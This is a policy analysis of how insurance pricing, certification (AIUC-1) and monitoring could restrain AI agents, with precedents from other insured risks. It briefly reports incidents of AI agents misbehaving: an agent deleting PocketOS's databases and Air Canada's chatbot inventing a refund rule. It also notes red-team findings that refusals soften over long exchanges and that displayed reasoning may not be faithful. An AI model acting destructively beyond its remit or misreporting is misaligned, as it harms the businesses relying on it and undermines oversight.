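- attribution: how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss.

The score is irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four factors. An action that only reads data has zero irreversibility, so it scores zero however uncertain or wide-ranging it is. Editing a file with a saved history rates 0.10 for irreversibility, sending an email 0.80, completing a payment 0.90 and permanent deletion 1.00. The weights vary by field. For example, attribution gets half the weight in finance, and blast radius gets the most in coding.

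Requiring approval can lower the premium through this gate. Xu and colleagues say businesses should change the default ratings where backups or approval workflows make an action easier to reverse. If a clerk must confirm each refund, the agent's proposal is easy to cancel and should rate well below 0.90.

The method then combines the average score with the score of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a probability of failure. Together with the value at stake and the policy's terms, this gives an expected claim. The premium is:

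premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a markup on the expected claim, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for the risk of extreme losses.

In a worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates, then uses the program to rewrite records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. Editing the program scores 0.08, and rewriting the database scores 0.62. The estimated chance of failure is 22.1%, which gives an expected loss of $6,453 with $29,200 at stake. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administrative charge, the premium is $12,324.

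Few customers would pay 42% of the value at stake to insure one job. But the price depends heavily on whether the company can undo the damage. If it could roll back the database change, that action's irreversibility would fall from 0.90 to 0.20, and the same formulas would give a failure chance of about 7% and an expected loss of about $2,000.

### How well the method worked

Xu and colleagues first simulated 25,000 jobs for four types of customer. A flat price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, while a price based on the logs differed by $569. Flat pricing overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and undercharged financial deployments by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers then left, and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest ones.

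The study also used 1,000 real logs from coding agents, but assigned the jobs to invented customers. It set the method's prices using three customer types and tested it on the fourth, to check whether the method had just memorised the types. The average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for coding companies and from $6,080 to $1,890 for financial companies, though there were only 41 financial jobs.

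None of this involved an actual insurance claim. The researchers set how much each job could lose using their own rules, based partly on public incidents, so the error figures measure how closely the prices matched those rules. The simulated task was also easier than it would be in practice. The researchers generated each job's log from its hidden chance of failure with a little random noise, so the log nearly revealed that chance. On 5,000 real coding logs, the method gave a failed job a higher risk score than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

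An expert reviewed the labels for 300 jobs and left 295 unchanged, but the expert started from suggested labels. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning about losses in 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results can help compare pricing policies but don't show what an insurer should charge.

### Why accurate prices didn't prevent losses

The most important result for autonomy is that accurate prices alone did not reduce losses. On the real coding logs, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% when the system could also interrupt a risky job, for instance by sending it for review. The system interrupted a job when the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of interrupting.

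| Policy | Share of jobs interrupted | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate price, no interruptions | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Stop all deletions, database changes and payments | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Stop a job when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The first figure follows from the 72% reduction. Xu and colleagues conclude that prices transfer losses while controls prevent them. However, their test used logs of finished jobs, so it couldn't have shown prices preventing losses. Customers could not respond to a high price by adding an approval step, as the policyholder in Shavell's model does. The result holds for a deployer that pays its premium and changes nothing, which may describe many companies, but it isn't evidence that companies ignore prices.

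The interruption rule would restrain some agents and give others more freedom. It let more than 80% of the coding jobs run without interruption, so a company that now reviews every job would review far fewer if it adopted the rule. Xu and colleagues favor this change, arguing that companies should use human oversight where it reduces losses, not as a "default liability shield".

The assumed costs also show where review is worth paying for. The last column of the next table gives the cost of a review divided by the value of the assets at risk. If the only possible loss were all of those assets, the review would have to lower the chance of that loss by at least this much to pay for itself.

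| Customer | Average assets at risk | Cost of one review | Reduction in risk that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only work | $2,000 | $20 | 1 percentage point |
| Customer support | $12,000 | $45 | 0.4 points |
| Software company | $35,000 | $80 | 0.2 points |
| Financial operations | $250,000 | $220 | 0.1 points |

Review is most expensive in finance but also easiest to justify there. An insurer using this rule would therefore require approval for financial agents much more readily than for agents that look things up.

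### Why only agents with a defined role are insurable

Xu and colleagues argue that this kind of pricing works only if the agent has a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable jobs. According to their theorem, the more features an insurer needs to describe an agent's logs, the more past jobs it needs before pricing from the logs reliably beats a flat price. A defined role limits the number of features because the agent has a limited set of tools and a maximum number of steps. Doubling that maximum roughly doubles the number of past jobs required. An agent that may do anything has no such maximum, so the insurer can't know when it has seen enough jobs.

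The theorem makes simplifying assumptions, including that jobs are independent, which isn't true when a model update affects them all. But the practical argument doesn't depend on the mathematics. If an agent's job has no boundaries, the customer can't tell which activities the policy covers, and a claims adjuster can't explain why one job cost more to insure than another. Xu and colleagues wouldn't use their method for agents that explore freely, improve themselves or set their own goals.

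Requiring an agent to have a defined role restricts what it may do more than whether it may act without approval. A refund agent that can only look up orders and pay refunds has a defined role even if nobody approves its payments. An insurer that enforced this condition would discourage companies from deploying a general assistant with access to every system, but would not object to a narrow agent working alone.

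### Why metering usage doesn't price autonomy

Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on AI use, which insurers would need a way to measure. Model providers could supply data such as the number of requests to a model, much as tracking devices in commercial vehicles supply driving data. Light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, so cover could become affordable for small deployments.

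But such a meter gives a shop no reason to supervise its agent, because it doesn't record which actions matter. In the database example, rewriting the records was one of ten actions and accounted for 88% of the risk score, but an insurer that charged per action would attribute only a tenth of the premium to it. Metering could even encourage carelessness, since a shop could lower its premium by having its agent read fewer past orders before paying a refund.

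Insurers could use the same data feed to price autonomy if it recorded more than volume. Trout and colleagues list other data providers could share, including how often an agent makes payments or runs code, and whether human approval steps work as designed. An insurer could then charge for each unapproved payment. In the invented refund example, spreading the $83,300 difference in premiums over 90,000 refunds gives a charge of about 93 cents per unapproved refund. A clerk who takes one minute to approve a refund at $40 an hour costs about 67 cents, so the shop would keep the clerk however many refunds it handled.

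### Whether the difference is large enough

A lower premium can persuade a company to keep a clerk approving an agent's actions only if the saving covers the clerk's cost. The next table shows how many approvals different savings would pay for at 67 cents each. The smallest saving is based on a cyber insurance discount. Cowbell gives 5% off one of its policies to customers that share data from their security software, according to Sophos' *Adaptive Cyber Insurance (U.S.)*.

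| Difference in premium | Yearly amount | Approvals it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a $20,000 premium | $1,000 | 1,500 |
| 25% of a $100,000 premium | $25,000 | 37,500 |
| Top of AgentInsured's range minus the bottom, $5 million limit | $30,000 | 45,000 |
| Top of Harbor's range minus the bottom, $1 million limit | $40,000 | 60,000 |
| Invented refund example, fully priced by risk | $83,300 | 125,000 |

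The rows for AgentInsured and Harbor are generous because they assume that autonomy explains the whole range, with no effect from industry or safeguards. Even so, a shop with 90,000 refunds a year would drop approval in every case except the last. One minute per approval is also optimistic for more complicated work. Xu and colleagues assume that a customer support review costs $45, and at that rate even $83,300 would pay for only about 1,850 reviews.

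Businesses' willingness to pay also limits the difference in premiums. In the survey cited earlier, by the insurance industry's Geneva Association (2025), over two-thirds of businesses would pay at least 10% more for AI cover. Carrier Management (2025) reports that about half of the respondents would pay 10% to 20% more, and over 15% would pay more than 20%. In the United States, more than a quarter would accept a rise of 20%. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, less than 40% would pay even 10% more.

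The Geneva Association's February 2025 survey covered 600 insurance buyers in six countries, all from organisations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within three years. It asked about generative AI in general, not about agents or approval. Heavy users and firms that had already had serious incidents tended to be the most interested in cover, so insurers' most willing customers may also be their riskiest. Proeve's description of the market suggests that little of this interest has led to purchases, although a shortage of cover may be part of the reason.

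Even taken at face value, the answers leave little room for premiums to rise much with autonomy. The percentages apply to a company's existing insurance costs. A company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance and accepts a 20% rise would pay $20,000 for AI cover. Approvals could save it at most that $20,000, enough for 30,000 approvals. To justify $60,000 of approvals on the same basis, it would already need to spend at least $300,000 a year on insurance.

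A company can go uninsured if the premium is more than it will pay. In the refund example, going uninsured and letting the agent pay refunds alone costs $60,000 a year on average, less than buying cover with or without the clerk. A shop that could survive a $2 million loss might well choose this, and the premium would then have no effect on what its agent may do. A shop that couldn't survive the loss, or whose customers insisted on insurance, would have a stronger reason to buy cover and keep the clerk.

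Premiums are therefore most likely to affect autonomy where an agent takes a few expensive actions. Reviewing 100 large supplier payments a year at $220 per review would cost $22,000, which a plausible difference in premiums could cover. Many companies presumably already have someone check payments that large, so the premium would mostly give them a reason to continue.

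## Audits, certificates and monitoring as conditions of cover

When an insurer charges by risk, a deployer can keep its agent unsupervised by paying a higher premium. The refund shop in the earlier example could pay $100,000 instead of $16,700. A condition of cover is a requirement that the deployer must meet to be insured at all. If the insurer covers only shops where a person approves payments, the unsupervised shop can't buy the policy at any price.

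Conditions also require less knowledge than prices graded by autonomy, because an insurer can decide what it won't cover without estimating how much each autonomy setting adds to expected losses.

The more a deployer needs insurance, the more a condition of cover restrains it. A shop that could survive a $2 million loss might reject the condition, as it might reject a high premium, then go uninsured and leave its agent unsupervised.

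### Tests before the policy starts

Armilla tests AI models before insuring them. It also refuses to cover medical diagnosis. This condition is blunt because, unless Armilla makes exceptions, it excludes clinics where a physician checks every result as well as those where nobody does.

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test an underwriter could ask for. Applied to the refund agent, they would work like this:

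- **Benchmarks** put the agent through a standard set of questions and compare its score with other agents' scores. They help an underwriter sort applicants but say little about a particular shop.
- **Performance evaluations** give the agent realistic work, such as last month's refund requests with the correct answers already known.
- **Red teaming** is a deliberate attempt to break the agent, for example by posing as an angry customer over a long exchange. Trout and colleagues note that a refusal that holds on the first message often softens by the tenth.
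- **Chaos testing** introduces a fault, such as corrupted order records, to see whether the rest of the system notices.

Test results depend on how much access the applicant gives the testers. A tester who can only email the refund desk may never discover that the agent could also edit customers' bank details. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward deeper access with meaningfully lower premiums.

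Even a thorough test checks the agent only as the shop had set it up that day. If the shop raises the refund cap the next week, the test result no longer applies to the agent the insurer is covering.

### AIUC-1

A certificate makes such tests a standing requirement. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The company's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune that insurers can often make customers take certain steps to get certified.

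In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC explains that accredited outside auditors assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The July 2026 release of the standard has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Several require outside tests at least every three months, including tests of whether the agent invents facts or misuses its tools. AIUC revises the standard quarterly, and auditors reassess the full set of controls every year.

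The certificate covers named agents, not a whole company. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions alone. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks.

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced in February that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Customers use its platform to run more than three million voice agents for work such as customer support and sales. The agents underwent 5,835 tests, modelled on documented failures, in 14 risk categories. The announcement doesn't include the number of failed tests or the policy's limit or price.

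That is an average of about 417 tests per category. Passing all 417 would rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.7%, at 95% confidence. In the refund example, the costly failure happened once in three million refunds, and it would take about nine million tests without a failure to show that the rate was no higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIUC, because its testers attack the agent on purpose, and an agent that withstands attacks should fail less often on ordinary requests. But an underwriter needs to know how much less often, and can't work that out from the number of attacks.

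ElevenLabs built the platform, but its customers decide what their agents may do. ElevenLabs tells them that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer, whose voice agent answers property enquiries around the clock, completed certification in four weeks. AIUC similarly warns financial institutions in its comments that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use of the provider's system is properly set up.

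### Other standards

AIUC-1 has three main rivals. One is ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, which wrote the AI exclusions). The comparison below comes from Trout and colleagues. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for AIUC. They add that the other co-authors checked the comparison for accuracy but take no position on AIUC-1's merits.

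| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | International Organization for Standardization | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Cloud Security Alliance | AIUC |
| First release | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Revised | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Quarterly |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
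| Minimum test scores | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invented answers | Not mentioned | Recommends safeguards | Covered by a general check on outputs | Requires safeguards and outside tests |

ISO 42001 is mostly about how a company manages AI, so a refund shop could probably meet it with any of the four settings in the earlier table, as long as it documented its choice and tested the agent. STAR for AI gives much more detailed technical guidance but focuses on cybersecurity.

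That focus matters because an agent can do great damage without any breach of security. Cyber insurers typically reward multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), software that detects intruders, and backups. None of these would have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from inventing a refund rule. The agent that deleted PocketOS's databases had valid credentials, so a second proof of identity would probably have made no difference. Some cyber controls can still limit the damage agents do. A token with fewer permissions would have restricted what the PocketOS agent could delete, and good backups make any deletion less harmful.

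Insurers can benefit from an audit even if it doesn't predict losses. Trout and colleagues expect that a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case in a US court by itself, but that the records behind it will help lawyers defend the policyholder. They also expect courts to look to the NIST framework more than to ISO 42001, as courts have done with the two bodies' cybersecurity standards. An insurer that mainly wants to win lawsuits therefore has reason to require good records, however much freedom the agent has.

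### Which requirements limit autonomy

AIUC-1 lists what a company should do under each requirement and what it may do in addition. Some whole requirements are optional.

| AIUC-1 control | Effect on the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limit data access to what the task needs | Fewer permissions | Should |
| Restrict the agent to approved tools | Fewer permissions | Should |
| Set rate limits and transaction caps | Smaller losses from unapproved actions | Should |
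| Require human approval for sensitive operations | A person decides | May |
| Flag high-risk outputs for human review | A person may look | Optional requirement |
| Let users pause or stop the agent | A person can intervene | Optional requirement |
| Name someone to approve changes to the system | None directly | Should |
| Log what the agent does | None | Should |
| Log human approvals | None | May |

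AIUC expects controls that limit what the agent can reach and how much it can spend, but it lets the company decide whether a person approves anything. In an example from AIUC's comments, where an agent attempts an unauthorised refund, the controls are approved tools, transaction limits and records of each tool call, with human approval as an optional supplement.

A shop whose agent pays whatever it calculates would have to add limits to meet the standard. The shop with the $200 cap would also need a rate limit, which would stop 1,000 small refunds from adding up to $200,000. But the standard doesn't set the size of the cap, so a $50,000 cap would also meet it unless the auditor objected.

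These limits can do more for an insurer than a clerk can. Suppose the refund agent may pay at most $200 per refund and 25 refunds an hour. A fraud ring that controlled it over a 48-hour weekend could take at most $240,000 instead of $2 million. If the yearly chance of such an attack is still 3%, the expected loss is $7,200 and the premium, at a 60% loss ratio, is $12,000, compared with $16,700 for a shop with a clerk and no cap. The shop would need someone to handle refunds above $200, and legitimate customers might wait on busy days, but the insurer would have no reason to require a person to approve the rest.

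Other guidance is stricter about human involvement. *Secure agent tool usage*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, calls for both rate limits and a human checkpoint before high-risk operations that change something. An insurer that enforced the "rule of two" described earlier would also require a person to take over the refund agent's payments, but AIUC-1 doesn't include that rule.

A condition of cover could also make it harder to loosen an agent's limits later. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an agent after any material change, including a higher transaction limit, a different approval threshold or greater autonomy. If an insurance policy required reassessment after the same changes, a shop would need another assessment before raising its cap from $200 to $2,000. AIUC-1 itself is more lenient. It requires approval for changes such as removing a safeguard, but from a named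 person at the company that wants the change.

### Monitoring while the agent runs

At Trout and colleagues' four-month doubling time, the length of task a coding agent can finish grows by about 70% between quarterly tests. A shop can also change its agent's permissions in a minute. Continuous monitoring would catch changes that a test or yearly audit misses.

Harbor plans to go further and block bad actions. If it succeeds, its monitoring software would enforce the conditions of cover. If a shop has promised to cap refunds at $200, for example, the software would block any larger refund. The insurer wouldn't have to trust the shop's application form or wait for a claim to learn whether it kept the cap.

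Monitoring can also replace people. A shop that can tell its board that software checks every payment has less need of a clerk and may let the agent do more. If the software blocks only unusual payments and sends those to a person, the agent would have more autonomy than when a clerk approved every payment. This arrangement would resemble Xu and colleagues' interruption rule.

Trout and colleagues want model providers to share data for pricing, which insurers could also use for monitoring. They expect the market to start with frequent, labour-intensive audits and later reserve those for the riskiest agents. For a smaller customer, the provider could report which model version the business uses and whether it has turned off the provider's safety filter. Summaries of the agent's work could show that a customer service agent had started giving financial advice, which the insurer never agreed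 to cover.

The shop would presumably have to agree to share these records, and some would contain its customers' private messages. A provider also has an interest in the outcome of a claim, because the records might show that its model was at fault. It may see only that the agent requested a payment, while the decision to release the money happened in the shop's own software.

AIUC also cautions against relying on a model's displayed reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. It recommends recording the agent's inputs, the tools it used, its permissions, and whether a person approved or overrode it. Those records would show an insurer how much autonomy the agent really had.

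### When the policyholder misstates its controls

When a condition of cover depends on the applicant's word, the insurer may not dispute it until after a loss. In Travelers v. International Control Services (2022), Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy it had issued to an electronics manufacturer. The company had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication to protect administrators' access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to the rescission within two months of the lawsuit, so the court never ruled on whether it had misled the insurer.

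The same could happen to the refund shop. Suppose it pays a $16,700 premium after stating that a person approves every payment, when nobody does, and then loses $2 million to a fraud ring. If the insurer rescinds the policy, the shop normally gets its premium back and bears the whole loss. This gives an honest and well-informed shop a strong reason to keep its clerk. The incentive is much weaker if the finance director who signed the application didn't know that the operations team had turned approval off.

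Supervision of an agent is also harder to describe accurately than a login. A clerk who releases 200 refunds with one click, for example, has technically approved them all. An insurer would get a more useful answer by asking whether the software holds each payment above a stated amount until a named person releases it, because logs could confirm this. AIUC-1 doesn't guarantee such logs, since it makes recording human approvals optional.

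Rescission generally concerns what the policyholder said before the policy began. A shop that truthfully reported its approval process in January and suspended it for the Christmas rush didn't lie on its application. To refuse a claim over the suspension, the insurer would need a condition that applied throughout the year. Trout and colleagues suggest that falling out of compliance with a standard could give insurers grounds to refuse a claim. They also describe a gentler process, in which an auditor finds problems, the insurer helps fix them, and a customer that doesn't fix them faces a higher premium or loses its cover at renewal.

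Insurers may restrain agents better by warning customers about lapses early than by searching for lapses after a loss. A shop that fears such a search after every large loss gets less value from the policy and may not buy it. If the insurer instead points out a missing cap, the shop can add one before anything goes wrong.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Its staff also help applicants find and fix their shortcomings before certification, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A company in this position could be tempted to write requirements that its customers already meet, or to pass a customer it has advised.

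AIUC can reply that others check its work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI, the British standards body, audits applicants' governance, policies, processes and operational controls against the scheme. This helps, but AIUC runs the technical tests itself, and they are the part of the assessment that shows what an agent does when someone tries to trick it. The Cloud Security Alliance has contributed to AIUC-1 and added AIUC-1 certificates to a public registry, so it is a partner in the scheme as well as a source on it.

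AIUC's supporters also argue that insurance makes the tester careful. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with guests from AIUC and one of its auditors, claim that insurance-backed testing gives the tester "skin in the game". Trout and colleagues argue more generally that audit firms usually lose little when they are wrong, whereas insurers pay for bad decisions. That is true of the carrier that pays the claims, but a startup that arranges the cover loses much less unless its commission falls when claims rise or it puts up some of the money. The carrier has a strong reason to check AIUC's work, and it can refuse to back policies if certified agents prove costly.

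AIUC discloses its commercial interest and supports letting financial institutions use other frameworks. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every insured agent passes the same tests, a weakness those tests miss could exist in all of them, and the insurer's customers might fail for the same reason.

A company that doesn't like AIUC's conditions can buy cover from a less demanding seller, such as Testudo. Trout and colleagues argue that a recognised standard would set a minimum for everyone and so stop insurers from competing in a soft market by loosening their conditions. This would work only if most insurers refused to cover uncertified agents, and there is little sign that they do.

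### Certificates as a reason to give agents more freedom

ElevenLabs presents its certificate as a way for customers to "move from pilot programs to production-grade deployment". Kvist says in the same announcement that the standard addresses the risks that keep businesses from using agents at scale. People presumably watch many pilots closely, so a business that moves to full use may well reduce supervision because it has a certificate.

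Companies would have even more reason to do this if the certificate also protected them in court. Trout and colleagues describe proposals for governments to license private bodies to test AI products. If a product passed, the law would presume that its maker or user had taken due care. They warn that a law could lock in a standard that is out of date, easy to game or unrelated to actual risk.

The case for certificates is that many businesses will deploy agents anyway, and it is better if those agents have caps, restricted tools and regular tests. A certificate makes a shop safer if it would otherwise have let its agent pay any amount, but may not if the shop would otherwise have kept a clerk. Whether certification restrains agents overall depends on how many shops of each kind there are, as in the earlier example of 100 shops. Sellers have an interest in describing the first kind to regulators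 and the second to customers.

### Whether certified agents fail less

The available figures on certified agents describe the tests they took, not how often they failed afterwards. The ElevenLabs policy dates only from February 2026. Trout and colleagues present the early years of auditing as a way to learn which controls reduce losses and which tests predict them, and they don't claim this is known yet.

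If certification halved the yearly chance of a large loss, from 3% to 1.5%, an insurer would need claims data from about 1,500 certified and 1,500 uncertified businesses over a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few insurers of AI agents are likely to have that many similar customers, and the standard would have changed four times by the end of the year.

Certified companies may also be more careful to begin with, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. A fairer study would compare companies that narrowly passed the tests with companies that narrowly failed them. AIUC is well placed to do this because it holds the test results and could obtain claims records from the carriers behind its policies. Kvist told Fortune that AIUC would track where agents go wrong.

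## What insurers achieved with earlier risks

Nobody can yet show that certified agents fail less often, but insurers have tried for over a century to make other customers more careful, and some of those efforts are well documented. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) collects cases where insurers reduced harm and cases where they didn't. Trout did the research before joining AIUC. Insurance makes people less careful, so by the paper's test insurers reduce harm only if their prices, inspections and conditions more than offset that effect. To restrain AI agents for long, insurers would also have to keep this up in years when claims are low and rivals cut prices.

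### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is one of the best examples of insurers helping to reduce harm. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' confidential files on finished claims to identify what went wrong and recommend better practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted them. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

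Pooling the files helped because deaths were rare even at the start. A hospital that anaesthetised 10,000 patients a year would have seen about one death a year at the old rate and one a decade at the new one. No hospital could have learned much from so few cases, but a reviewer with files from many insurers could see the same mistake recurring.

New equipment is a rival explanation for the tenfold fall. Over the same period, hospitals bought pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and monitors that show whether the patient is breathing out carbon dioxide. These warn staff of a breathing problem while there is still time to fix it, and hospitals might have bought them without an insurance discount. But insurers could also have encouraged the purchases, since claims files could show which deaths a monitor would have prevented and a discount could help pay for one. It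 is therefore hard to say how much of the fall insurers caused.

A second statistic is weaker evidence of improved safety than it appears. Death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% by the 1990s. But if 56 of every 100 claims were severe, and minor claims then rose from 44 to 119, the severe share would fall to 32% with no drop in the number of severe claims.

The improvement lasted, and anaesthetists' premiums fell in dollars and relative to other doctors', although the average paid claim grew. A monitor also stays in the operating theatre after the discount that helped pay for it ends.

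### Electrical goods, cars and factories

Insurers have sometimes reduced risk by making products safer instead of changing how customers behave. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tested electrical equipment when electricity was a new fire hazard. According to Trout and colleagues, the UL mark came to determine whether a product was insurable, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. An insurer could check for the mark without monitoring how anyone used the product. The number of fires this prevented is hard to estimate, because builders, electricians and fire brigades were also learning to deal with electricity. But once the law required the mark, an insurer could no longer win customers by ignoring it. Unlike an AI agent, a certified lamp stays much the same after the test.

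Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety after the Second World War. It rates how well cars protect people in a crash, so a manufacturer with a poor rating risks losing sales. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this reduction to design changes manufacturers made in response to the ratings. They also mention that deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century. That is much weaker evidence of the institute's effect, because well over half the century had passed before it existed, and roads, driving laws and emergency medicine improved too.

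Neither example depended much on what individual customers paid. Studies of drivers test the effect of prices more directly, and their results are mixed. One that Trout cites found strong evidence that buying car insurance made drivers less careful. Another, by Jin and Vasserman, looked at US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and they became 30% safer once monitored.

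In the early 1900s, US lawmakers made employers responsible for workers' injuries and required them to insure. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery explains part of the decline. Clear liability also helped, because insurers that couldn't dispute fault could save money only by preventing injuries.

### Nuclear power

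American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers that covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers and inspects each site. It uses the results in calculating an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. Nuclear insurance premiums differ by up to about 40%.

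After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators realised how much of their potential loss was uninsured. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits operators, sends people from other plants to inspect, and pools incident reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own, backs the scheme, and operators with good results pay lower premiums. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, while each plant produces more energy.

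Insurers also estimated the risk of reactor accidents more accurately than the government did. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one such accident every four years, rather than one every 200. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

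Insurers can't take all the credit for safer nuclear plants. A federal regulator also oversees the plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators knew that another accident could turn the public against the whole industry. The insurance market is also unusual, because American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some compulsory cover and a government backstop stands behind the insurers. A plant that pays a surcharge on that cover can't get a cheaper quote elsewhere, whereas a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can go to another insurer if it dislikes the terms.

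### The hopes for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents. In both cases the technology changes quickly, insurers have few reliable loss records, and many customers depend on the same few suppliers.

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits. In 2002 California became the first US state to require companies to report breaches of personal data, and people whose data had leaked began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it and $170,000 for notifying people.

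In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this didn't happen. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires but rarely checked the answers with technical tests. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. Most insurers set prices by revenue and industry, so companies learned that better security wouldn't lower their premiums. Some insurers did offer discounts of up to 25%, but when they didn't check the answers, a company could get the discount without taking the precaution.

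*How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* similarly notes that early researchers expected insurers to reward spending on security before an attack, but that this had not worked out as predicted. Insurers had more influence after an attack. They controlled which investigators customers used, negotiated prices in advance, and stopped sending work to firms that did a poor job.

### The ransomware shock and the price cycle

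For several years, cyber insurance looked like an easy source of profit. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout treats anything below 40% as a sign that insurers may be charging too much. Premiums stayed stable until 2019. With such margins, insurers had little reason to demand better security, and those that did risked losing customers to more lenient competitors.

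Ransomware attacks then surged, with criminals locking companies' files and demanding money to release them. Loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums sharply. Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift* (2022) reported that customers were paying more for less cover.

Trout blames the surge in ransomware claims on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on systems that their IT departments hadn't prepared. Schwarcz and Wolff see the surge as proof of how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing ransomware, and they date it to 2019 and 2020. If claims were already climbing in 2019, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

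Insurance may also have encouraged the criminals. If an insurer will reimburse a ransom, the victim has less reason to refuse, and attackers have more reason to pick insured companies. Trout calls this third-party moral hazard, because insurance can change the behavior of outsiders as well as the policyholder, and compares it with kidnap insurance. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning kidnap insurance reduced kidnappings. Where it is legal, insurers have worked hard to avoid encouraging the crime, and some scholars think they could do so because there were only a few of them. The problem should be smaller for a refund agent, because it pays or refuses a fraudster without considering whether the shop is insured.

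The shock led insurers to a lasting agreement on a few security controls that customers must have, including MFA and endpoint detection, which is software that watches each computer for signs of an intruder. They also began scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. Trout and colleagues think underwriters could have spread MFA much earlier and reduced the damage if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements sooner.

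Prices then fell, and by late 2025, according to Trout, both premiums and loss ratios had returned to pre-pandemic levels. Early reports suggested that even the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, hadn't raised premiums much. In January 2026 Trout still described cyber insurance as profitable, with losses under control. Trout and colleagues wrote in July that yearly premiums worldwide had only just reached $16 billion, half of which insurers passed on to reinsurers. After the Hugging Face break-in that month, the insurers who reviewed their cyber policies discussed wording, not higher prices.

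A cycle like this can easily obscure the reward for being careful. Suppose cyber cover costs $20,000 a year, or $15,000 with a 25% discount for MFA. If market prices double, the careful company's premium rises to $30,000 although its security hasn't changed. If prices then halve, a company without MFA saves $20,000 without improving its security, four times what MFA would have saved it at the original price. The MFA requirement was more durable, since insurers still imposed it after prices had fallen.

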